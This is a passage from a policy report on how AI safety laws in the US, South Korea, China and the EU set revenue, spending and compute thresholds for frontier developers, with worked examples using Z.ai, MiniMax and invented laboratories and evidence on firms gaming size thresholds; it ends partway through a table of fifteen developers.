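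New York explicitly exempts some public research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists accredited colleges and universities that do academic research, along with Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing to the state's universities. The statute limits the university exemption to institutions in New York, so the Swiss universities would not qualify if they trained a much larger model and people in New York used it. Without large revenue, though, they would have only the basic duties. Academic work is a weak reason to exempt developers from incident reports, because stolen parameters are equally dangerous whoever trained them.

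A better stand-in for revenue is the yearly cost of an organisation's work on general-purpose AI, including the market value of any free computing it receives. Grants alone can be misleading. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. That is about $30 million a year over the project's five years, but a single year's accounts could show much more or less, depending on when the institute records the money.

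Donated computing can be worth far more than a developer's cash budget. A consortium of universities might have a $20 million grant and free use of 5,000 chips on a national supercomputer for a year. That is 43.8 million chip-hours, worth about $88 million at a rent of $2 an hour. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the consortium could train a model with almost 1.6 × 10^26 operations. It would have no sales and only the cash budget of a small startup, but counting the computing brings its yearly cost to $108 million, enough to pass a $100 million spending threshold. The supercomputing centre keeps a record of who used which chips and for how long, so a regulator could check the amount of computing without looking at the universities' accounts.

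## Comparing developers across countries

American thresholds are in dollars, while Chinese, Korean and European developers keep their accounts in yuan, won and euros. Applying the thresholds to these developers means converting their figures, and one common method gives a total twice as large as another.

### Exchange rates and purchasing power

A market exchange rate is the price at which traders exchange currencies. At the end of March 2026 a dollar was worth about 6.91 yuan, judging by the conversion in South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026). Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the rate at which the same basket of goods and services would cost the same in two countries. If food, rent and haircuts that cost $100 in the United States cost 350 yuan in China, the PPP rate is 3.5 yuan to the dollar. That is close to the World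 Bank's estimate for the whole Chinese economy, so a sum in yuan converts to about twice as many dollars at PPP as at the market rate.

Purchasing power parity (PPP) exchange rates are reasonable for comparing salaries, because a laboratory in Beijing can usually hire more engineers for $1 million than one in San Francisco. They work poorly for chips and cloud computing, which sell at world prices, and American export controls can make advanced chips more expensive in China. If a Chinese developer spends most of its budget on computing, converting that budget at the PPP rate makes it appear to have about twice the computing it has.

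Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, listed in Hong Kong under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives R&D expenses of 3,180 million yuan and total pay of 1,363 million yuan for the whole company. Even if every employee worked on research, at least 1,817 million yuan of the R&D expenses paid for computing and other things. The table converts these sums into millions of dollars, rounded to the nearest ten.

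| Method | Staff | Computing and other costs | Total R&D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything at the market rate | 200 | 260 | 460 |
| Everything at PPP | 390 | 520 | 910 |
| Staff at PPP, the rest at the market rate | 390 | 260 | 650 |

Z.ai spent less than $1 billion in 2025 by all three methods. The mixed method is the fairest, but its total is probably still too high because some of the staff sell software. GF Securities' *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026), a Chinese broker's report, puts computing fees at 1.15 billion yuan of the roughly 1.6 billion that Z.ai spent on R&D in the first half of 2025. If computing made up the same share of R&D spending all year and the rest went to staff, the mixed total falls to about $585 million.

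PPP also makes AI researchers look cheaper than they are. Statisticians calculate PPP from ordinary prices, but leading researchers in Beijing can take jobs abroad, which pushes their pay towards the world level. Shares made up about 40% of pay at Z.ai in 2025, and their value depends on investors rather than local prices.

The choice of conversion method could matter for 2026. Mo and Baptista, in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, report R&D spending of 2.1 billion yuan for the first six months. If Z.ai spends the same in the second half, its annual total will be about $625 million at the market rate and $1.2 billion at PPP. The mixed method gives at most $870 million if staff account for the same share of spending as in 2025. A law would put Z.ai above $1 billion a year only if it applied PPP to the whole budget.

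Z.ai has already passed the FRONTIER Act's R&D threshold of $1 billion over 36 months. The company spent almost 7.5 billion yuan on R&D between January 2024 and June 2026, which is more than $1 billion at any market exchange rate in those years. Its revenue over the same period was about 2 billion yuan, far above the Act's $50 million minimum. The compute threshold probably keeps Z.ai outside the Act. For GLM-5, released in February 2026, the company reported 28.5 trillion training tokens and 40 billion parameters used for each token. The formula in the previous section gives about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the 10^26 threshold.

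A statute should specify the market exchange rate, averaged over the accounting period, because central banks publish it and a company can't easily dispute it. The mixed method is better for a researcher who wants to know how much work a budget paid for, but it requires a breakdown of costs that few developers publish.

### Chinese developers large and small

The table compares the 2024 figures that Z.ai and MiniMax published for their Hong Kong listings with those of China's three largest internet companies that train general-purpose models. All amounts are in millions of dollars, converted at market exchange rates.

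| Developer | Revenue | R&D spending | What the R&D figure covers |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| MiniMax | 30.5 | 189 | Almost entirely AI models |
| Z.ai | 44.6 | about 310 | Almost entirely AI models |
| Tencent | about 92,000 | about 9,800 | Games, payments, advertising, cloud and AI |
| Alibaba (year to March 2025) | about 137,000 | about 7,900 | Online shopping, cloud, logistics and AI |
| ByteDance | about 155,000, according to press reports | Not public | – |

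The revenue figures for the two small developers come from Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* and Caixin's *MiniMax's Hong Kong IPO Oversubscribed 1,848 Times as AI Frenzy Builds* (2026). Both companies had revenue below a tenth of California's $500 million threshold, an amount Tencent takes in about every two days.

A revenue test would have excluded Z.ai and MiniMax in 2024, which was defensible given their models. In its sustainability report, Zhipu (2026) describes GLM-4 as the first Chinese model to be measured against GPT-4. GLM-4 was released in January 2024, when GPT-4 had been on sale for ten months. MiniMax claimed that MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were then seven or eight months old. These are the companies' own comparisons, so the true gaps may have been wider. Both developers trailed the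 leaders, with research budgets between $189 million and about $310 million.

Z.ai's models then caught up faster than its sales did. The company claims that GLM-4.6, released in September 2025, wrote code as well as Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of the threshold. According to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, the company now claims that GLM-5.3 matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding flaws in software when it can read the code. Z.ai admits that the model does worse at exploiting those flaws, which is harder.

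The Standard also cites a J.P. Morgan note in which analysts expect 2026 revenue of 5 billion yuan (about $740 million), enough to meet California's revenue test from January 2027. But first-half revenue was only 954 million yuan, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Revenue Rises Nearly 400% as Cloud Business Gains Ground* (2026), so second-half revenue would have to be more than four times that to meet the forecast. If sales stay at the first-half level, Z.ai's revenue for the year will be below $300 million. Its market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) but has since fallen by almost half.

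MiniMax grew faster than Z.ai in 2025, but from a smaller base. Its revenue rose about 160%, to 539 million yuan (about $78 million), according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). Another year at the same rate would bring its revenue to roughly $200 million.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would have passed every revenue threshold in the American rules years before they trained a language model, so their revenue is a poor guide to their AI work. Their published R&D totals are little better because, like Alphabet's, they cover the whole group. Ranking the five companies by revenue is also misleading. Tencent had about 2,000 times Z.ai's revenue in 2024, but it was Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that came within about four months of the best closed models in the British tests of short hacking tasks.

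### What developers have to publish

How much an outsider can learn about a developer depends on where it is based and whether it sells shares to the public.

| Place | Listed company | Private company | State-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Audited annual accounts and unaudited quarterly ones | Usually nothing | Agency budgets and grants, except classified work |
| European Union | Audited annual accounts and half-yearly ones | Annual accounts in a national register, though small firms may leave out revenue | Large grants and contracts |
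| United Kingdom | Audited annual accounts and half-yearly ones | Annual accounts at Companies House, though small firms may leave out revenue | Annual accounts and many grants |
| China | Annual and half-yearly accounts, and quarterly ones on the mainland exchanges | Owners and registered capital, while revenue is optional | Budgets in broad categories |

The United States requires the least financial disclosure from private companies, and most of the leading developers have been private American companies. As a result, Z.ai's 2024 research spending is public, while OpenAI's budget is known mainly from leaks. The British company register helps only a little, because the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI's London subsidiary mostly record payments between companies in the same group.

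A private company in China must file an annual report with a national register but may keep its revenue and profit private. Outsiders can therefore find DeepSeek's registered shareholders but not its sales. Listed companies must publish these figures. MiniMax already does so every half-year in Hong Kong, and the share sale it is preparing in Shanghai would add quarterly reports.

State support is harder to trace than private funding because it can reach a developer as cheap land, computing vouchers or an investment by a city. For example, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested in Z.ai in 2025. Such an investment looks much like any other in a company's accounts, and non-cash support may not appear there at all.

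A single figure from a company's published accounts can be misleading. Z.ai's capital expenditure fell by 84% in 2025, from 462 million yuan to 75 million, because the company had stopped leasing most of its equipment, which it had booked as capital expenditure, and started buying computing as a service. The fall could be mistaken for a retreat from buying computing power, but Z.ai's R&D expenses rose by 45% in the same year.

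Tax records are not an easy substitute for the R&D figures in company accounts. China lets companies deduct an extra 100% of qualifying research costs from their taxable income. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports a tax effect of 139 million yuan from this deduction for 2025. At the 15% tax rate that some of its subsidiaries pay, this implies at most about 930 million yuan of qualifying costs, less than a third of the R&D in its accounts. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 2 billion yuan, nearly all of that year's R&D. A company that makes losses gains little from the deduction at first, which may be why the two years differ so much.

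A regulator can demand information that companies don't publish, but mainly from companies in its own country. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An American official who wanted to check how Z.ai divides its computing between research and customers would probably have to rely on its public annual report.

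### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea applies its financial test to the problem of foreign companies. Its AI Basic Act, which CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives in English, took effect on 22 January 2026 along with a decree that fills in the numbers. A foreign AI company with no address or office in Korea must name a local representative if it meets any one of three tests, as set out in International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

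- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of that year.

A company must also name a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct something. The representative is legally responsible for answering the government's inquiries and handling safety reports, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

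In Korea, a developer's safety duties depend on its model, not on these tests. The International Trade Administration lists the criteria as training compute above 10^26 operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on people's basic rights. A developer like Merrowby, the invented laboratory with a powerful model and no sales, would not be exempt for lack of revenue if it offered that model there.

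Exchange rates also complicate comparisons with the thresholds. The International Trade Administration converts 1 trillion won to $662 million. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* converts it to about $750 million, and the rate Cooley uses for fines would make it $700 million. An American company with sales of $690 million would be above the threshold at the first rate and below it at the other two.

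IAPP says the thresholds are so high that they shield all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the 1 trillion won test, but the AI revenue test is only 10 billion won, or about $6.6 million. MiniMax's revenue in 2024 was more than four times that and Z.ai's almost seven times, so both would qualify if worldwide AI revenue counts and they had no office in Korea. The criticism is much stronger if only AI sales to Korean customers count. In its summary, the law firm Shin & Kim mentions location only for the user test. The Asia Business Daily, describing a draft of the decree, reported that the 1 trillion won test uses sales "based on headquarters", which suggests worldwide revenue.

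Criticism of the penalties is more justified. A company that fails to name a representative faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $21,000. OpenAI took in that much revenue every 51 seconds in 2025. The ministry will also generally hold off on fines for at least the first year, except after serious harm such as a death. But it can order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which is a greater threat, at least for companies that want to keep their Korean customers.

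### The EU's lighter terms for small developers

The EU's AI Act sets no minimum revenue for the developers it covers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whoever trained it. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, whatever its size, unless it publishes its model freely and the model poses no systemic risk.

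Size comes in through the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code accepts that smaller signatories should have simpler ways of complying, and that some of them may be excused from some reporting. They can also ask the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, for help with evaluations. The EU defines the two groups that benefit as follows:

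| Group | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small and medium-sized enterprises | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-caps | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

The balance sheet total is the value of everything a company owns, including its cash. A company has to meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits. If another company owns at least a quarter of the developer, the EU generally adds some or all of that company's figures to the developer's.

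Mistral, a French company and Europe's strongest developer, shows the effect of this choice of limits. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so its balance sheet is far above €129 million. Its chief executive put its annualized revenue at more than $400 million in early 2026, up from about $20 million a year before. If revenue grew by the same percentage each month in between, it came to about $127 million over the year, or roughly €110 million. With fewer than 750 staff, Mistral could therefore have counted as a small mid-cap for 2025 on turnover, despite having raised more than ten times the balance-sheet limit in a single round.

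Mistral will almost certainly exceed the turnover limit in 2026. But a company usually keeps its status under these EU definitions until it has been over the limits for two years in a row, so Mistral might keep the lighter terms until its 2027 accounts close.

A laboratory with no sales gets even more lenient treatment. Safe Superintelligence had $3 billion from investors in early 2025, but with about 20 employees and no revenue it would have counted as a small enterprise. The American revenue tests have the same weakness, though it does less damage in Europe. A small signatory may get simpler forms and more help, but it still has to assess and reduce the risks of its model, because the Act requires that of anyone whose model poses systemic risk.

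### Worldwide and local turnover

Most of these rules count sales everywhere, and the exceptions come mainly from competition law.

| Rule | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Revenue, with affiliates | No geographical limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Revenue and AI spending, with affiliates | No geographical limit |
| South Korea | Total revenue | Apparently worldwide |
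| South Korea | Daily users | Korea only |
| EU code of practice | Staff, turnover and balance sheet | Worldwide |
| EU AI Act, maximum fines | Turnover | Worldwide |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Turnover, OR market value | EU only for turnover |
| UK digital markets law | Turnover above £25 billion, OR above £1 billion | Worldwide for the first sum, UK only for the second |

Whether a threshold counts worldwide or American revenue could matter a lot for companies like Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai's company, Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports that substantially all of its revenue comes from mainland China, while MiniMax earns most of its money from consumers abroad who subscribe to its apps, according to Caixin. Suppose each company grew to $800 million a year, with 5% of Z.ai's sales and 70% of MiniMax's in the United States. Both would pass a $500 million threshold on worldwide revenue, but only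 MiniMax would pass on American revenue, with $560 million compared with Z.ai's $40 million. Z.ai's low American sales would be a poor measure of how many Americans used its models, though, because they could download them for free.

Korea's user test measures local dependence better because it counts people who pay nothing. However, it also misses people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

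Worldwide turnover is also a sensible basis for fines, because it keeps them in proportion to what the company can pay. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be billions of dollars. For Z.ai, it would have been about $3 million on 2025 revenue, so the €15 million limit would apply instead, which is about a sixth of that revenue.

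### Naming a developer and reaching it

A revenue test can put a Chinese company on an American list, but a fine is hard to collect from a developer with no assets in the United States. Z.ai is close to having none there, because all of its long-term assets are in China.

Developers with customers abroad are more exposed to legal pressure from other countries. In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California, claiming that its video generator copied their characters. They sought damages that could reach $75 million, more than twice MiniMax's 2024 revenue. MiniMax has a reason to respond because it depends on foreign subscribers, while a developer that gives its models away abroad and earns its money at home has much less to lose.

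The American government has other ways to pressure foreign developers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The restriction can make training slower and more expensive, but it doesn't affect models already released.

Open-weight models also spread through companies that had no part in training them. Knowledge Atlas Technology states that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent integrated GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release. About three-quarters of Z.ai's revenue in 2025 came from models that it installed on customers' own computers, where it has less control over their use than in its own cloud. A regulator that can't reach the developer may still be able to reach the large companies that host its models. For example, it could require an American cloud company to have an open-weight model tested before offering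 it to customers. Such a rule wouldn't cover people who run the model privately, but it would cover the many businesses that rent their computing.

A list for safety research and a list for enforcement should therefore name different developers. Researchers need to study the developers with the most capable models, regardless of country or revenue, so Z.ai and DeepSeek belong on their list. Researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which makes these companies' models easier to study than those of a secretive American laboratory. Financial data is useful to researchers mainly as an early warning, for example when a developer with less capable models suddenly increases its research budget.

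An enforcement list should start with developers that have an office, assets, paying customers or a legal representative in the country. Revenue or spending can then determine how much each developer has to do. If a developer has none of these ties, the list should name the company that hosts its models. Alibaba would appear twice, because it trains its own open-weight models and also runs a cloud business that offers other developers' models to customers abroad.

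## How thresholds age and how firms respond to them

A threshold that fits today's developers may stop fitting them, because companies adjust their figures to stay below it or because the industry outgrows it. California's law, the first in the United States to apply a financial test to AI developers, took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how developers respond. Economists have studied similar thresholds in labour, securities and tax law for much longer.

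### Staying small and reporting small

French labour law places many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, such as setting up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates cover about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but an unusually large number of French firms reported 49 employees, and there were fewer firms than expected at every size well above 50. From this shortfall, the researchers inferred that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

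But firms report their own number of employees on their tax returns. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated firm sizes from social security records, which list every paid job and are hard to falsify, and the peak at 49 disappeared. About half of firms understated their size even far from the threshold, often by one or two people, but near 50 employees about 70% did. Some firms with more than 70 employees still declared 49. Firms risked no substantial penalty, because the number doesn't normally affect their tax. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a declared size of 50, but there was no jump at a recalculated size of 50.

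Garicano and colleagues had also tried social security data and found a similar cost, because their estimate depends mainly on the shortfall of larger firms and not on the peak. The cost is therefore still in dispute. The evidence of under-reporting is convincing, though, and it matters for AI laws because a developer that decides for itself whether its revenue is below $500 million is in much the same position as a French firm that reports 49 employees on a form nobody checks.

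American companies have stayed below a regulatory threshold by changing both their business and what they report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires an outside auditor to assess a listed company's financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies with somewhat larger ones before and after the Act, using 6,946 yearly observations. The Act made exempt companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay below $75 million the next year, in a sample where 77% did so overall. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders.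 They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter that ended on the day their float was measured.

The effect was small and did not last. Dharmapala (2023, *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*) collected public floats from annual reports for 1993 to 2015 and compared the number of companies just below $75 million with a smooth curve fitted to the rest. After the Act, there were 151 more observations just below the threshold than the expected 1,121 (13%), nearly all of them before 2010. Companies that stayed below the threshold seem to have reduced their float by at most $1.2 million, or less than 2%. Dharmapala warns that the reduction could be small because float is expensive to manage rather than because compliance costs are low. But Congress's audit office, GAO, found that compliance costs were only 19% higher for companies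 above the threshold than for exempt ones, which suggests that the incentive to stay below it was fairly weak.

The American rules measured a company's float on a single day, so companies could time bad news around it. An AI law can avoid this by using a total over 36 months, as the FRONTIER Act does. The American rules also made leaving the stricter group much harder than entering it. Until December 2005, a company had to keep both its float and its revenue below $25 million for two years to leave, so one with a float of $80 million gained nothing by shrinking slightly. An AI law could likewise keep a developer covered until its revenue or spending had been below half the threshold for two years.

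### Moving research costs

Firms can also respond to thresholds based on R&D spending by relabelling other costs as R&D. China's InnoCom programme gives qualifying high-tech firms a 15% income tax rate, compared with a standard rate of 33% before 2008 and 25% since. To qualify, a firm had to spend at least 5% of its sales on R&D before 2008, and has since had to spend at least 3%, 4% or 6%, depending on its size.

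Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found from the firms' tax returns that many reported R&D just above the required share. In 2011 the programme raised reported R&D by 25% at large firms, 17% at medium ones and 10% at small ones. But other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same thresholds. Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, so a firm could relabel management costs as research.

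Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm chooses how much real research and how much relabelling to do, and fitted it to the data to separate the two. They estimated that 24.2% of all reported R&D was relabelled. In an earlier version of the study, relabelling accounted for about 30% of the increase in reported R&D, according to Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds* (2018).

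A tax break rewards a company for reporting more R&D, whereas a safety duty rewards it for reporting less. An AI developer just above a spending threshold would therefore try to move costs out of development:

- **Computing.** It could charge shared or idle chips to customer service.
- **Staff.** Engineers who build training systems often keep the product running too, and the company decides how to divide their time.
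- **Data.** It could record payments to people who rate a model's answers as quality control.
- **Free access.** If it offers a free chatbot partly to collect conversations for training, it could book the whole cost as marketing.

Hiding the total would be harder. In China, the tax office receives invoices from a firm's trading partners, which makes it difficult for the firm to invent expenses. A cloud company's invoices would make it equally difficult for an AI developer to hide its computing bill.

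Developers also have reasons to report high R&D. The United States gives tax credits for research, and investors prefer a company whose computing goes into future models over one that uses it all to serve customers. A regulator could ask for the tax return and the investor accounts along with the safety filing. The definitions of research differ, but a developer that claimed $1.2 billion of research for tax purposes and $950 million for the safety law would have to explain the gap.

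### Why fast-growing developers gain little

If an AI developer could hide 24.2% of its real spending, the same share as Chinese firms relabelled, it would stay below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold until it had spent $1.32 billion. Merrowby, the invented laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year, would spend the extra $320 million in eleven weeks.

The same is true of revenue. A company that understated its revenue by a quarter would not appear to reach the $500 million threshold until its actual revenue was $667 million. This would delay its duties by three years if revenue grew 10% a year, five months if it doubled every year, and six weeks at Anthropic's twelvefold growth in 2025. A calendar-year test could lengthen these delays, as explained earlier. At the assumed $3 million a year for the heavier duties, a five-month delay would save about $1.25 million, so the company would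 gain little by falsifying its accounts.

Holding back real growth would be even less attractive. A developer with revenue of $450 million that expected to triple it would have to give up $850 million in sales to save $3 million in compliance costs. Growing companies in other industries don't seem to linger near thresholds either. According to Cooley, an SEC staff study found that newly listed companies with public floats between $75 million and $250 million were unlikely to stay in that range for long.

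The incentive is stronger for developers that grow slowly, such as a publisher of free models with a steady research budget just above the threshold.

### How long a fixed threshold separates anyone

A $500 million revenue threshold distinguishes between frontier developers only while some of them are below it. If a company's revenue multiplies by *g* each year, it takes ln(*B*/*A*) ÷ ln(*g*) years to grow from *A* to *B*. The table gives this time for several growth rates.

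| Revenue multiplies each year by | From $100 million to $500 million | From $500 million to $5 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 4.0 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 12 | 8 months | 11 months |

The threshold no longer distinguishes among the leaders. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was 26 times the threshold and Anthropic's was nine times. It still separates the leaders from their followers, but may not for long. If MiniMax's revenue keeps growing by 160% a year from $78 million in 2025, it will reach about $527 million in 2027, and California's revenue test would cover the company from January 2028 (leaving the compute threshold aside). By then the test would mainly exempt developers that sell little or nothing, such as Merrowby.

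Raising the threshold to keep pace with the leading developers' revenue would be a mistake. In 2024 the threshold was 1.3 times Anthropic's revenue. To keep that ratio in 2025, legislators would have had to raise it to about $5.9 billion. That would have exempted many developers because one company's revenue had grown, even though nobody's models had become safer.

Inflation is a better reason to raise a threshold, but a minor one. If prices rise by 3% a year, a fixed $500 million threshold will be worth only $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the law will gradually cover slightly smaller companies. Adjusting for inflation would raise the threshold to $672 million by then.

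Falling training costs matter much more and are a reason to lower a spending threshold. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited earlier, a capability that needs $1 billion of computing today will need about $63 million in three years. Over the same period, adjusting for inflation would raise a $1 billion threshold to $1.09 billion, more than 17 times the new cost. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because R&D spending also includes salaries, which haven't fallen in the same way. But even if the cost fell only fourfold, adjusting for inflation would still move the threshold in the wrong direction.

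Whether a spending threshold should rise or fall depends on which developers the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover those at the frontier, lawmakers could reasonably raise the threshold as the leaders' budgets grow. If it is meant to cover every developer that can build a model capable of helping with a biological weapon, they have to lower the threshold as building such a model becomes cheaper, so a single amount cannot serve both purposes.

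### Who can change the threshold

An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power after opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The California Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. If legislators passed a bill in September 2027 adopting a recommendation from that report, the new threshold would probably apply from January 2028.

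| Rule | Who changes the threshold | Review | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after a recommendation | Yearly | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department official | At least every two years | Up only |
| Anthropic's proposal | Automatic for inflation, otherwise not specified | At least yearly | Up with inflation, otherwise not specified |
| American bank-size rule | Congress | None scheduled | Up or down |

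Under the bill text from the US House of Representatives, the Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice. The official would have to consider more efficient algorithms and chips, changes in training costs, and inflation. Greater efficiency and lower costs can be reasons to lower a threshold, but the official would have no power to do that. If a dangerous model could be built for $200 million, the official could only publish a finding that no increase was warranted and wait for Congress to act.

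Allowing the official only to raise the threshold protects companies from an agency that keeps expanding its own reach. It also means the official can remove developers that were wrongly included but cannot add those that were wrongly left out.

Anthropic (2026) proposes adjusting its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, but not its $1 billion threshold for research spending. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academia and civil society and safeguards against too much discretion. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less training compute, and suggests that a capability threshold might then make sense. Such a threshold would deal with falling costs much better than an inflation adjustment, but somebody would have to test the models of developers below the financial thresholds.

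Thresholds that aren't regularly reviewed tend to change rarely but by large amounts. In 2010 Congress set $50 billion in assets as the size at which American banks faced stricter supervision, and in 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion. Prices had risen by only about 15% over that period, so the increase was more a change of policy than an adjustment for inflation. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $210 billion, failed in March 2023, and people still disagree about whether the old rules would have saved it.

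Changing one threshold can also make it inconsistent with others. In 2018 the SEC raised the limit for a "smaller reporting company" from $75 million to $250 million in public float but left the Sarbanes-Oxley audit threshold at $75 million. Cooley's *SEC Amends ‘Accelerated Filer’ Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020) explains that some companies then counted as small under one rule and large under the other. The SEC did not exempt those with low revenue from the audit requirement until 2020. AI developers could face the same confusion if California changes its $500 million threshold and New York and Illinois keep theirs.

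One compromise would let an agency raise or lower a threshold by up to 25% a year, with six months' notice. Companies could plan for these changes, but three years of maximum cuts would lower a $1 billion threshold only to $422 million, which may still be far too high if costs fall as fast as they have in the past.

### Naming developers by judgement or by score

A fixed threshold is predictable because a company can work out its status from its own accounts. It also prevents an official from exempting a friend or singling out a critic. Naming developers individually could fit the risks better, since a regulator could consider test results, security and internal use.

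American financial regulation shows the drawbacks of relying on judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a council of regulators that could put a financial company other than a bank under stricter supervision if its failure might threaten the economy. The council chose four companies, including the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife soon sued, and a federal court overturned the decision in March 2016. By late 2018 the council had released the other three from this supervision. An AI developer could release several generations of models during a similar lawsuit.

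Regulators instead use a score to identify globally important banks. The score is based on indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border business, links to other financial institutions, how hard the bank would be to replace, and complexity. On each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for a group of the world's largest banks. Banks with an average score of at least 1.3% go on the list, and supervisors can use their judgement to add others. The list has about 30 banks, and those with higher scores must hold more capital.

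An AI regulator could use a similar score. The table applies one with four equally weighted indicators to Merrowby, Sedgeby (an invented open-weight publisher) and the supermarket chain from earlier sections. All the shares are made up.

| Share of the total for all developers | Merrowby | Sedgeby | Supermarket chain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI development spending | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Compute of largest training run | 7.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
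| Users | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Downloads of open-weight models | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Average | 2.5% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

With the banks' cut-off of 1.3%, the score would cover Merrowby, which has no revenue, and Sedgeby, which spends little. It would exclude the supermarket chain despite its $50 billion in sales. None of the revenue or spending thresholds discussed so far classifies all three correctly.

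But this result depends on the choice of indicators. Without the downloads indicator, Sedgeby's average would be 0.7% and it would not be covered. Companies would lobby over the indicators and then adjust their figures to suit them, as some banks do by shrinking their balance sheets at the end of the year. A small developer would also find it hard to predict its score, because the score depends on what all the other developers do.

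A relative score needs no adjustment for inflation, since rising prices affect every developer's figures. But a developer's score can fall while its models remain just as dangerous. If every other developer quadrupled its spending and its largest training run while Merrowby's stayed the same, Merrowby's average would fall from 2.5% to about 0.7%. The regulator would drop Merrowby from the list, although its researchers would still be using the same model.

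For a safety law, a fixed threshold with a limited power to name other developers is probably better than a score alone. The threshold would settle most cases without argument. The regulator could name a developer below it for one year at a time, after publishing its reasons, and the duties would continue during any appeal. A strong result on a test of cyberattack skills would be a good reason to name an open-weight publisher like Sedgeby. Merrowby would be harder to identify because the regulator can't test a model it doesn't know about, so the regulator would need an earlier sign, such as a report of the laboratory's spending or rented computing.

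## Applying the screens to actual developers

Merrowby and Sedgeby are easy to classify because their figures are invented. Many real developers publish only some of the figures needed to apply these rules, and whether a company is covered can depend on a figure the company hasn't published.

### Fifteen developers in 2025

The table gives figures for 2025, the year a calendar-year test would use in 2026. Dollar amounts are in billions. Training compute is in units of 10^24 operations, so the threshold in most American laws is 100 and the one in Anthropic's proposal is 10. The letters show where each figure comes from: A for audited accounts, C for a company's own statement, E for an estimate or press report, and M for a stock market price. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

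| Developer | Revenue | R&D spending | Valuation | Largest training compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 13.1 A (leaked) | 19 E | 500 E | about 220 E |
| Anthropic | 4.6 A | at least 1.2 E | 183 E | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | about 403 A | about 61 A | over 3,000 M | at least 50 E |
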